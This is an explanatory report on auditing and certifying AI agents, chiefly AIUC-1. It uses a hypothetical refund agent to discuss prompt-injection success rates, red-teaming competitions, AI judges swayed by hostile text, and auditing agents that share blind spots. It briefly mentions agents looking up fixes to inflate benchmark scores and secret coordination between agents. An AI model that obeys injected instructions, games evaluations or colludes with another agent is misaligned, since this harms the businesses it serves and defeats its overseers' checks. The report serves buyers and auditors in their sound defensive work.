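Suppose one in 10,000 possible messages reliably produces an unauthorised refund. A tester who draws 2,000 messages at random will miss it 82% of the time and report no failures. The tester's upper bound of 0.15% would be correct, since the true failure rate is 0.01%. But a fraudster who finds that message can use it successfully every time until the shop notices, and can sell it to other people.

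Dattani says that AIUC's simulations, which use a production-like mix of scenarios, help estimate the distribution of losses for insurers, who care about averages over many customers. The approach also works reasonably well for hallucinations under D002. Ordinary customers ask odd questions, but they aren't searching for questions that the agent gets wrong, so a realistic sample can predict the error rate in production.

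Tests for prompt injection and tool misuse need an attacker who adapts. The result might then read "three experienced testers spent five days each and obtained no unauthorised refund". This isn't a percentage, but a buyer can compare the testers' effort with what a fraudster would be willing to put in.

### How well agents resisted attacks in 2026

The best public numbers are about models, and most come from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by type of environment, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the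 time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the test may have been small. The two percentages equal 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, so if there were only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made the difference in just three.

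By July, Anthropic was reporting results for Claude Opus 5 on a newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen operation. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's centre for AI standards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for an attacker with 15 attempts.

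| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate with a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and published these figures itself, so an outsider's comparison would be more convincing. Still, a vendor that builds the refund agent on one of these models instead of another could change its exposure by a factor of ten without changing any other control.

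Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample, which they surely weren't, the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios would be 2.3%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

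Not every developer publishes enough for such comparisons. In the spring of 2026, a second VentureBeat article found that Anthropic tested four kinds of environment and showed how much more often attacks succeeded with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, from an internal test that used known attacks on connections to outside services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had a public set of 97 agent tasks but no results for repeated attempts. A vendor that builds on a model without such results has to run its own tests.

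An attacker's success rate over repeated attempts has to be measured, because the formula for independent attempts overestimates it. In the screen-based test of Opus 4.6, a rate of 17.8% per attempt would make success within 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from 2025 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula would have predicted 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

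This is probably because test cases differ in difficulty. If attacks always succeed on a fifth of the cases and never on the rest, the success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 200. So the formula can overstate the success rate of repeated attempts in a benchmark, though it understates the danger from a fraudster who finds one reliable weakness.

### Public competitions

Large public competitions resemble real attacks more closely because participants can learn from their failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

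The participants averaged almost 600 attempts each. At a success rate of 0.5%, 600 attempts would produce about three successes, so a typical participant who made all their attempts against even the most resistant model in the competition would have succeeded.

Opus 4.5 therefore has two published rates for a single attempt, 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% in the earlier benchmark. Both can be correct for the same model because the competition's rate includes every clumsy first try, whereas the benchmark used what The Decoder calls a "very strong" attack. A vendor could choose which number to quote, so a rate is nearly useless without a description of the attacker.

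The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise systems or carry out unintended financial transactions, which would include the refund attack. Gray Swan has also set up a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent software. The report calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though Reflection is a co-sponsor. Testing finished products would help buyers more than another ranking of models, because a product includes the permissions and checks around the model.

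### Deciding whether an attack worked

For the refund agent, a program can often do the scoring by checking whether the stand-in payment service paid a refund for another customer's order. Other outcomes need judgement, such as whether a reply revealed a supplier's prices in different words or gave harmful advice. Paying people to read thousands of transcripts every quarter would be too expensive, so testers often use a second AI model to judge them.

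When successful attacks are rare, small errors by the judge can greatly distort the reported success rate. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 1%. A judge that misses one success in five and wrongly flags 1% of the failed attacks will report 16 real successes and about 20 false ones. The reported rate is then 1.8%, nearly double the true rate.

A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 36 flagged transcripts, but the missed successes are harder to find. If people check a random 299 of the transcripts that the judge passed and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its error rate among them is 1%. The 2,000 transcripts could still include about 20 undetected successful attacks, although 2,000 clean tests were supposed to rule out a rate above three in 2,000, or 0.15%. A vendor that reports no failures based on an AI judge has therefore shown much less than the 0.15%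 bound suggests, unless somebody has also tested the judge thoroughly.

The AI judge also reads the attacker's text, so hostile instructions might influence its verdict. Scoring actions from the tool-call records is safer wherever possible, with the judge kept for cases where only the wording matters.

The 2025 draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, tests how well a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. It measures the share of acceptable responses under normal conditions and again under attack, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". If 98% of responses are acceptable normally and 90% under attack, the gap is eight percentage points. The same evaluators judge both conditions, so if they are slightly too strict in both, both numbers fall and the error partly cancels out. MLCommons then puts the result into one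 of five grades, which gives a reader more information than a pass or a fail.

### When the vendor knows the test

The MLCommons benchmark uses publicly known attacks, which makes results comparable but also lets vendors prepare. A developer can train a model on these attacks, and a vendor can write a filter that recognises them. Neither is wrong, since real attackers use known attacks too, but the score is then weak evidence of resistance to attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

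The competition organisers face this problem as well. They give the full data set to the British and American government institutes, and they give each developer the attack data for its own models to help repair them. Part of a model's improvement in the next round may therefore come from repairs to particular weaknesses. He and Zharmagambetov want to hold new rounds every quarter because benchmarks become saturated and obsolete. TechFeed reports that this had already happened to the predecessor of the benchmark in the table, with Claude models reaching nearly perfect scores on the older benchmark.

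Meyer says that AIUC reruns its tests each quarter to catch changes in the product or the underlying model. If AIUC reused the same prompts, vendors that read their reports would gradually learn them. A certification body could keep a fixed set of tests to measure change from one quarter to the next, and a hidden set that it replaces every time. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, keeps part of its tests secret and gives its sponsors no privileged access to them.

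In its response to the FSB, AIUC warned that relying on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of certified agents have passed the same tests, they may share a weakness that those tests don't cover, and one attack could work on many of them.

### Copies of the real system, and keeping them isolated

Testers can't freely attack the refund agent while it serves customers, since a successful attack would pay out real money. They normally attack a copy, which may differ from production in ways that change the result. The gap between the coding and screen results for Opus 4.6 shows how much a model's surroundings matter. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a similar effect on programming skill, though it did not measure resistance to attack. The same OpenAI models scored higher in OpenAI's own agent software than with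 a bare command line, by between 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5.

A test of the refund agent should therefore use the same model, instructions, tools and filters as the production system, and the tester should list every remaining difference.

AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems in 2026, so isolating the test environment is itself a security control. The refund agent's test copy should have no internet connection except to named stand-ins for outside services. Its credentials should work nowhere else, and its customer records should be invented. Somebody should use a system that the agent can't alter to watch outgoing connections, and should be able to stop the test.

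Isolation also helps prevent agents from raising their scores by looking up answers instead of solving the problems. The Center for AI Safety found that coding agents allowed to run any command could look up existing fixes in a project's history or on the internet.

However, a tightly isolated copy can be less realistic. A stand-in payment service might accept a request that the real one would refuse, or the reverse. The sensible compromise is to run the attacks in the isolated copy and then confirm the important limits in production with harmless requests, such as a $51 refund on a test order.

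### Is it really pass or fail?

According to the notes to a March 2026 episode of the GRC Engineer podcast, *AIUC-1*, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". The claim is partly right. A vendor can buy a template for a security policy, but a template won't stop its agent from leaking data to a tester, so the tests give a buyer information that no document review could provide.

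But AIUC's July text doesn't set a threshold for passing, and "pass" has no meaning without one. Suppose the threshold were no failures in 2,000 tests. An agent with a true attack success rate of about one in 2,900 would pass half the time, by luck. If the vendor could repeat the full set of tests until the agent passed, an unchanged agent would pass within four tries 94% of the time. The same agent would fail at least once 94% of the time if it had to pass every quarter for a year.

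A more lenient threshold avoids leaving the result to chance, but it lets an agent pass even though some attacks worked. With a limit of 1%, up to 20 of 2,000 attacks could succeed. Whether this is acceptable depends on the damage each one could do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for attackers who adapt as a meaningful risk.

The vendor can also fix vulnerabilities before the certificate is issued. In Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the stated outcome of the testing phase is that vulnerabilities have been found and fixed. This improves security and is probably the most useful part of the certification process. It also means that a vendor can fail a test and still be certified, so a buyer should ask what failed at first and whether the retest included new attacks.

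The bank considering the refund agent would learn most from the details behind the verdict: how many distinct attacks the testers tried for each risk, how many succeeded, what the testers knew about the agent, and whether they could adapt their attacks. It should also ask whether ordinary code would block a forbidden refund, because a model that follows hostile instructions in 2% of attacks does far less damage if such a check is in place.

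## Judging whether the auditor is independent and competent

The bank has to judge the refund agent's auditors as well as their findings. Everything it learns about the audit comes from people the vendor pays. An auditor who hopes to keep the vendor as a client may hesitate to report a weak control, and even an honest auditor may miss one if they have never tried to attack an agent.

### What AIUC does and how it earns money

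According to its filing with the FSB, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and reviews the auditors' material before issuing a certificate. It also accredits the auditors, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do most of these jobs.

| Job | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC | ISO and IEC |
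| Approves the auditors | AIUC | An accreditation body, usually a national one |
| Audits the controls | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses | A certification body that the company chooses |
| Attacks the agent | AIUC | Nobody |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC | The certification body |
| Pays for the work | The vendor | The company |
| Earns money from insuring the certified product | AIUC | Usually nobody |

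Under both schemes, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged trust in SOC 2. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says it only assesses companies and never advises them. That prevents it from auditing its own advice, but it still has a financial incentive to keep the vendor as a client for the next year's audit.

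AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described how the company earns money in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. An agent's developer pays AIUC a yearly fee of five to six figures, depending on the product's size and risk, and decides after a year whether to renew. AIUC can lose a customer by failing the customer's agent. Mindgard knows of no direct rival to AIUC yet, but if one appears, AIUC will face more pressure to be lenient.

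AIUC also helps some vendors pass. Dattani said AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees at the start, and that AIUC worked with it "in a much more hands-on way" to put safeguards in place and fix what the tests had found. The company probably needed the help, and its agent is probably safer as a result, but AIUC then had to judge safeguards it had helped build. A tester who recommended a filter may find it awkward to report that the filter doesn't work.

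AIUC also offers insurance. When the company launched, Fortune (2025) described its offer as standards, audits and liability cover. AIUC told Reinsurance News that it ties the cost and availability of cover to audit results. A vendor with a good result can therefore get a certificate and cheaper insurance from the same company.

AIUC's statement of interest to the FSB didn't mention insurance, though the word "Underwriting" in AIUC's name makes the business fairly clear. In the same statement, AIUC asks for transparency about assessors' conflicts of interest, so a full disclosure would have included its own insurance business. According to Fortune (2026), AIUC also helps to fund a non-profit, founded by a former policy chief of OpenAI, that calls for independent audits of the most advanced AI systems.

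### Whether insurance would punish a lax certifier

The podcast's host compared AIUC to credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Many highly rated bonds then failed. Kvist replied that agencies such as Moody's had only their reputation at stake, whereas AIUC will lose money if the agents it certifies cause losses. He pointed to Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers funded around 1900 to test electrical products and whose UL mark still appears on light bulbs.

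How much AIUC would lose depends on its contracts. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers supply the capital and pay the claims, and AIUC's pay depends on the profit they make. Mindgard, citing media reports, names Beazley as one of these insurers. Mindgard also says AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn more when claims are low.

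Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor pays AIUC $60,000 for certification and $100,000 for a year's insurance. AIUC keeps 10% of the premium as commission and gets another 10% if claims stay low. If the agent then causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays for it, while AIUC loses a $10,000 bonus and keeps $70,000. If AIUC had sold 50 such policies and its bonus depended on all of them together, the same loss could cost it $500,000. AIUC's incentive to audit carefully could be weak or fairly strong, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the contract.

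Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. That threat is probably a stronger deterrent than a lost bonus, but a lax certifier could collect fees for several years before enough claims came in to show that its certificates were worthless.

The incentive also applies only to losses that the insurance covers. If a vendor buys a certificate but no policy, AIUC's insurance business loses nothing when the agent fails. Kvist says that certificate and insurance customers overlap a lot, though he gave no figure. Even if the agent is insured, the fraudster's ten refunds of up to $50 each would cost the shop at most $500, which is below any plausible deductible. The insurance would therefore give AIUC very little reason to worry about small thefts, though it would give AIUC a reason to worry about a flaw that drains a bank's accounts.

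Someone other than the insurer also bears any very large loss that exceeds the policy's limit. AIUC claimed at its launch to offer cover of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs bought the first policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. That policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

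A policy's exclusions matter as much as its limit. If a policy excluded fraud by outsiders, AIUC would lose nothing when a prompt injection succeeded, and the insurance would give it no reason to test for one. Insurers use exclusions when they are unsure of a risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, the law firm Fenwick reports. Such exclusions make specialised cover more useful to vendors, but a bank should read a vendor's policy before relying on it.

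Finally, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses and how large the losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says these data are missing and proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply them. Dattani agrees that insurers see few of the smaller losses, because companies write them off. AIUC's answer is to use the results of its attacks as synthetic data for pricing.

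That is sensible when nothing better exists, but it makes both the certificate and the price of the insurance depend on AIUC's tests. If the tests miss a weakness, AIUC will certify the agent and the insurer will charge too little. Only claims can expose the mistake, and there have been few so far. Underwriters Laboratories had an advantage because, by Kvist's own account, it began with insurers that already had data on what was going wrong.

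AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance for the developers of the most advanced AI, so that an insurer with its own capital at risk assesses each developer. AIUC's partner insurers also have their own capital at risk, so they have more reason than anyone else to check AIUC's work. A bank would learn a lot from hearing that one of them had repeated AIUC's tests and got the same results.

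### How ISO's rules separate the roles

Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to sell advice on the systems they certify. Nobody who took part in an audit can decide whether to grant the certificate. The certification body must also identify threats to its impartiality, including those from its sources of income, and show an accreditation body how it deals with them.

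ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO published it in July 2025, arguing that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency in AI (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it to assess the certifiers.

Neither document applies to AIUC-1, which certifies an agent and not a management system. A closer model is ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, which ISO says certifiers can combine with ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certification body to own the scheme and test the products itself, so AIUC could apparently keep doing both. But the body may not advise clients on the products it certifies, so AIUC would have to stop giving small vendors hands-on help or move that work to a separate company.

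These rules still let the audited company choose and pay its certifier. Pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that professional standards are not enough to deal with this conflict of interest.

### What happens when the audited company pays

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before.

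For the other half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Outside technical staff then visited a random sample of these plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had made up passing numbers. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

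Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skills were the same in both, so the old system must have caused much of the false reporting. But the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements.

AIUC could adopt most of this design. Vendors could pay into a fund, AIUC could assign an accredited firm at random, and a second firm could repeat a sample of the checks, such as the $51 refund. AIUC already reviews the auditors' material before it issues a certificate, which is a weaker form of that second check. But in the process AIUC described to the FSB, nobody repeats AIUC's own tests. The insurers or a group of large buyers would be better placed than AIUC to pay for that.

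Random assignment would be harder with only a few accredited firms, some of which may know nothing about a particular kind of agent, such as voice agents. The second team would also have to test the same version of the agent, since an update could change the results even if both audits were honest. Plants in Gujarat had reason to clean up because a regulator could penalize them after an honest report, whereas a vendor that fails AIUC-1 can go on selling its agent without a certificate.

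Security certification has had similar trouble. In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Bond and Anderson compare modern certification in banking with the 1970 report for the US Department of Defense from which much of it descends. Murdoch, Anderson and a colleague at Cambridge had earlier examined two models of card terminal used in British shops. Both had passed a security evaluation, but the researchers still tapped the connection between the card and the terminal, in one case with a bent paper clip, and recorded the card's details and PIN.

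The maker of a terminal usually chose and paid the laboratory, while shops, banks and cardholders bore the cost of fraud. The Cambridge group also couldn't get the evaluation reports, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the laboratory had overlooked the attack or had never tried it. AIUC-1 is more transparent if vendors actually give customers their full reports.

In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for audits, of supplying fabricated evidence and compliance reports. Delve denied this, saying that its software organises evidence and that independent auditors issue the reports. These are allegations, not findings. But even if Delve's account is accurate, a customer such as the bank relies on an auditor it has never spoken to. The bank can ask who introduced the auditor to the vendor, then contact the auditor directly to confirm that the report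 is genuine and find out which checks the auditor's own staff did.

### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that audits of agents need three separate grades of independence, each from 0 to 3, instead of the usual label of independent or not. The "principal" grade covers who controls the auditor, the "substrate" grade covers the models, tools and other technical parts that the auditor's AI shares with the agent under audit, and the "evidence" grade covers who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

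| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Another version of the model, with some shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Another model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
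| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, who uses the vendor's own model to review the agent's account of itself. The auditor's grade is 3, but the grades for the model and the evidence are both 0, so the overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a dishonest vendor needs only one weak point. It can influence the auditor, rely on a blind spot shared by the agent and the model reviewing it, or alter the evidence.

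The substrate grade, the most unusual of the three, matters because auditors increasingly use AI models to read logs and judge transcripts. If the refund agent follows the line in the fraudster's PDF, an auditing agent built on the same model may be fooled by it too.

Let p_A be the chance that the first agent misses a fault, p_B the chance that the second one does, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

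Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

If two agents each miss 10% of faults, using both reduces the share missed to 1% when their misses are independent, but leaves it at 10% when their misses are perfectly correlated.

Extra reviewers don't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. With n reviewers and the same correlation between each pair, the number of effectively independent opinions is

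n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together gave about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Buying models from several vendors therefore adds less independence than the number of vendors suggests, at least for the kind of judging in that study.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that a conventional internal audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, which is the result people are most likely to quote. In their example, an agent checks a company's invoices, and an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the checks, based on the provider's logs. The audit is hypothetical, and they chose the parameters for the calculation.

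They assumed that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share. The chance of a shared miss is therefore γ = 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. The remaining misses happen independently, with probability q:

0.10 = 0.09 + (1 − 0.09)q, so q ≈ 0.011

Pr(both miss) = 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

The second agent also misses 0.0901 / 0.10, or 90.1%, of the faults that the first agent missed, so it catches 9.9% of them. The last assumption is that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, perhaps because a manager would prefer to keep the rest quiet. The team would then report 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the faults that the first agent missed.

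When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the shared portion from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting these figures as detection rates for real systems. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find, so it covers only what the second agent contributes.

The 5.9% applies to two kinds of fault, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and a duplicate invoice with changed payment details. The audit never finds two other kinds, an operator rewriting the log afterwards and secret coordination between the two agents. This second result depends less on the chosen numbers. The model assumes that neither of these faults leaves a usable trace in logs that the provider can edit, so a better auditor with the same logs would not find them either.

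The model also suggests that a company should buy different technology and better-protected records before it buys an external audit. In the model, an external firm that uses the vendor's model family on tamper-evident records finds 8.9% of the faults in its worst category. An internal team that uses different technology on better-protected records finds 51.6%. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but the comparison suggests that a bank should check more than whether the auditor is external.

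Taking the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade can hide large differences. Among combinations with an overall grade of 1, the modelled worst-case detection rate ranges from zero to 51.6%. Multiplying the three grades predicts the worst case slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them is clearly worse, since it overrates the configuration in 92% of the 64 possible combinations. A bank should therefore ask for all three grades and treat the overall one as a rough summary.

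Under these rules, an AIUC-1 audit of the refund agent would get 2 for its principal, because the vendor pays a separate organisation. If AIUC grades its transcripts with an AI model and doesn't say which, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. The evidence grade would also be 1 if any important conclusion depended on ordinary logs from the vendor or its provider. The overall grade would then be 1. AIUC could raise the substrate grade by having people or ordinary code repeat the important checks, or just by disclosing that it uses a different model family and different tools.

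However, the three grades don't reflect some of AIUC's own conflicts of interest. The principal grade would be 2 whether or not AIUC sold insurance, wrote the standard or helped the vendor fix its agent. A bank would have to ask about those roles separately.

### Who vouches for the auditor's skill

An auditor of the refund agent has to understand access controls, payment systems and how text can mislead a model. Few people know all of this, so a firm usually needs a team. Under AIUC-1, the team that audits the controls and the team that attacks the agent work for different companies, and the skill of one team is not evidence of the skill of the other.

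AIUC accredits the firms that audit controls. It watched Sensiba carry out an audit before granting it full accreditation, which is a better check than a written exam. But AIUC needs more accredited firms to sell more certificates, so it has a reason to approve them. AIUC runs the attacks on its own authority.

Accreditation for one standard can look like accreditation for another. The British certifier BSI audits operational controls for AIUC-1. Its page for this service, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, advertises accreditation from ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain, and states that this accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation is good evidence that BSI audits management systems properly, but it doesn't mean that any of the three bodies has examined BSI's work on agents.

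Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has proposed a fuller system. Overseeing bodies would regularly test auditors against a skills framework, keep public registers, handle complaints, and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Auditors would also carry professional indemnity insurance once the market offers it, so a client could recover money after a negligent audit. For a bank, the disciplinary record might be the most useful part, because it shows what went wrong on real jobs, which a list of qualifications does not.

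A direct test would be better still. AIUC could give each accredited firm two copies of a mock refund agent, one with ten planted faults and one with none. It would then count the faults the firm found and the false alarms it raised on the clean copy. The false alarms matter because an auditor who objects to everything will find all ten faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for both figures wherever somebody has measured an auditor's performance. They cite a company that tested its own verification software on 60 clean cases and reported no false alarms, though that software doesn't audit agents.

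### California's register of AI auditors

California has begun to regulate who may audit AI. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and the governor signed a companion law, SB 813, the same day. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the sponsor of AB 1405 said companies shouldn't grade their own homework. Neither law requires a company to get an audit to do business in the state, despite that headline.

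AB 1405 requires auditors to register with a state agency from 1 January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists what they must submit: contact details, the laws they audit against, any certifications or accreditations they hold, a description of their services, and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. These details make auditors easier to compare and trace. None of them shows that an auditor can find a fault in an agent, so registration is weak evidence of competence. Auditors must also display their registration number in advertisements for these audits, and some buyers will surely mistake it for a state endorsement.

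The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor can't take a job if a financial or other interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity", and can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so that somebody can check the work after an incident. These rules resemble ISO's more than the Gujarat experiment, since they restrict the auditor's interests without much changing the market for audits.

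SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" with state credentials. An audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm, which should increase demand for audits and also for lenient auditors. AI Frontiers raises the concern about leniency for such schemes in general, because developers would typically choose and pay their certifier. On 18 September the governor ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at companies developing the most advanced AI.

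AB 1405 will probably change little for AIUC-1 directly, because AIUC-1 is a private standard and, according to Mondaq, AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that audits the refund agent against AIUC-1 and also checks its compliance with a California law would apparently need to register only for the legal compliance check. If AB 1405 did apply to AIUC-1 audits, AIUC would have to explain how it can objectively test safeguards it helped to install, in agents whose insurance it profits from.

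## Reading a certificate and keeping it valid

Once the bank trusts the auditors, it still has to work out what their findings cover. The vendor will probably send a certificate for the refund agent, which may be only a page long, and the full audit report if the bank asks. The bank should request the report because it contains most of the answers the bank needs. If the vendor refuses to share it even under a confidentiality agreement, the bank has little more than the vendor's word that the audit covered anything relevant.

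### What to read, in order

The bank should first check which product and configuration the report covers. It can compare the product name and edition with those in its contract, then look for the model version, tools and data flows. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. If the report doesn't name the tools, the bank should assume the auditor examined the simplest edition the vendor sells, and ask about every connection it plans to switch on.

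The bank next checks which release of the standard the auditor used, since AIUC changes the requirements from one quarterly release to the next. If the vendor can't name the release, the bank can find out when the audit began and assume the auditor used the release in force that day.

The dates need more care because each kind of document has its own cycle. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin, which sells a customer service agent, writes that the certificate stays valid only if technical tests are done at least every three months. If the latest test is five months old, the vendor has missed one. It is less clear whether a bad result would also suspend the certificate, so the bank should ask. A SOC 2 Type 2 report whose period ended in March gives the bank no evidence about August.

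An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate runs for three years with annual surveillance audits, according to Sprinto's *ISO 42001 recertification*. Press coverage can confuse these audits with recertification, which is normally a more thorough check. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, first received this certificate in March 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* describes the following year's audit as a recertification, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* also calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better.

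The bank then needs a list of the optional items the vendor selected. Without that list, the bank should assume the vendor selected none. For the refund agent, that would mean assuming no human approval of large refunds and no policy check before each tool call. Companies certified against ISO/IEC 42001 have a similar list, the statement of applicability, which records the controls they apply and their reasons for leaving others out. Sensiba's sample scope statement cites version 2.0 of this document, dated 19 October 2024, so a buyer can ask for that version.

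Exceptions are the problems the auditor found. A company can have exceptions and still hold a valid certificate. For example, Sprinto says that under ISO/IEC 42001 a company has 90 days to close a minor nonconformity, while a major one delays recertification. AIUC suggested to the FSB that assurance records list open findings and conditions, and show whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted or suspended. If the vendor's report contains no exceptions, the bank should ask whether the auditor found none or the vendor sent a shortened version.

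The bank needs the latest quarterly test results on prompt injection and tool calls. Without them, it knows that somebody attacked the agent but not how often the attacks worked.

Finally, the bank should look for the duties the vendor leaves to its customers, which SOC 2 reports list as "complementary user entity controls". AIUC-1 includes a document dividing security duties between the vendor and the customer only as a "may" under E017, which is itself optional, so a certified vendor might not have one. In that case, the bank should assume it is responsible for everything it can configure. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for AI customers similarly make the customer responsible for designing and enforcing controls within its own organisation.

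### Which document supports which claim

Fini, another vendor in this market, writes that most regulated buyers eventually ask for certificates for both the company and the agent. The table shows why. It applies only if each document is current and covers the right product.

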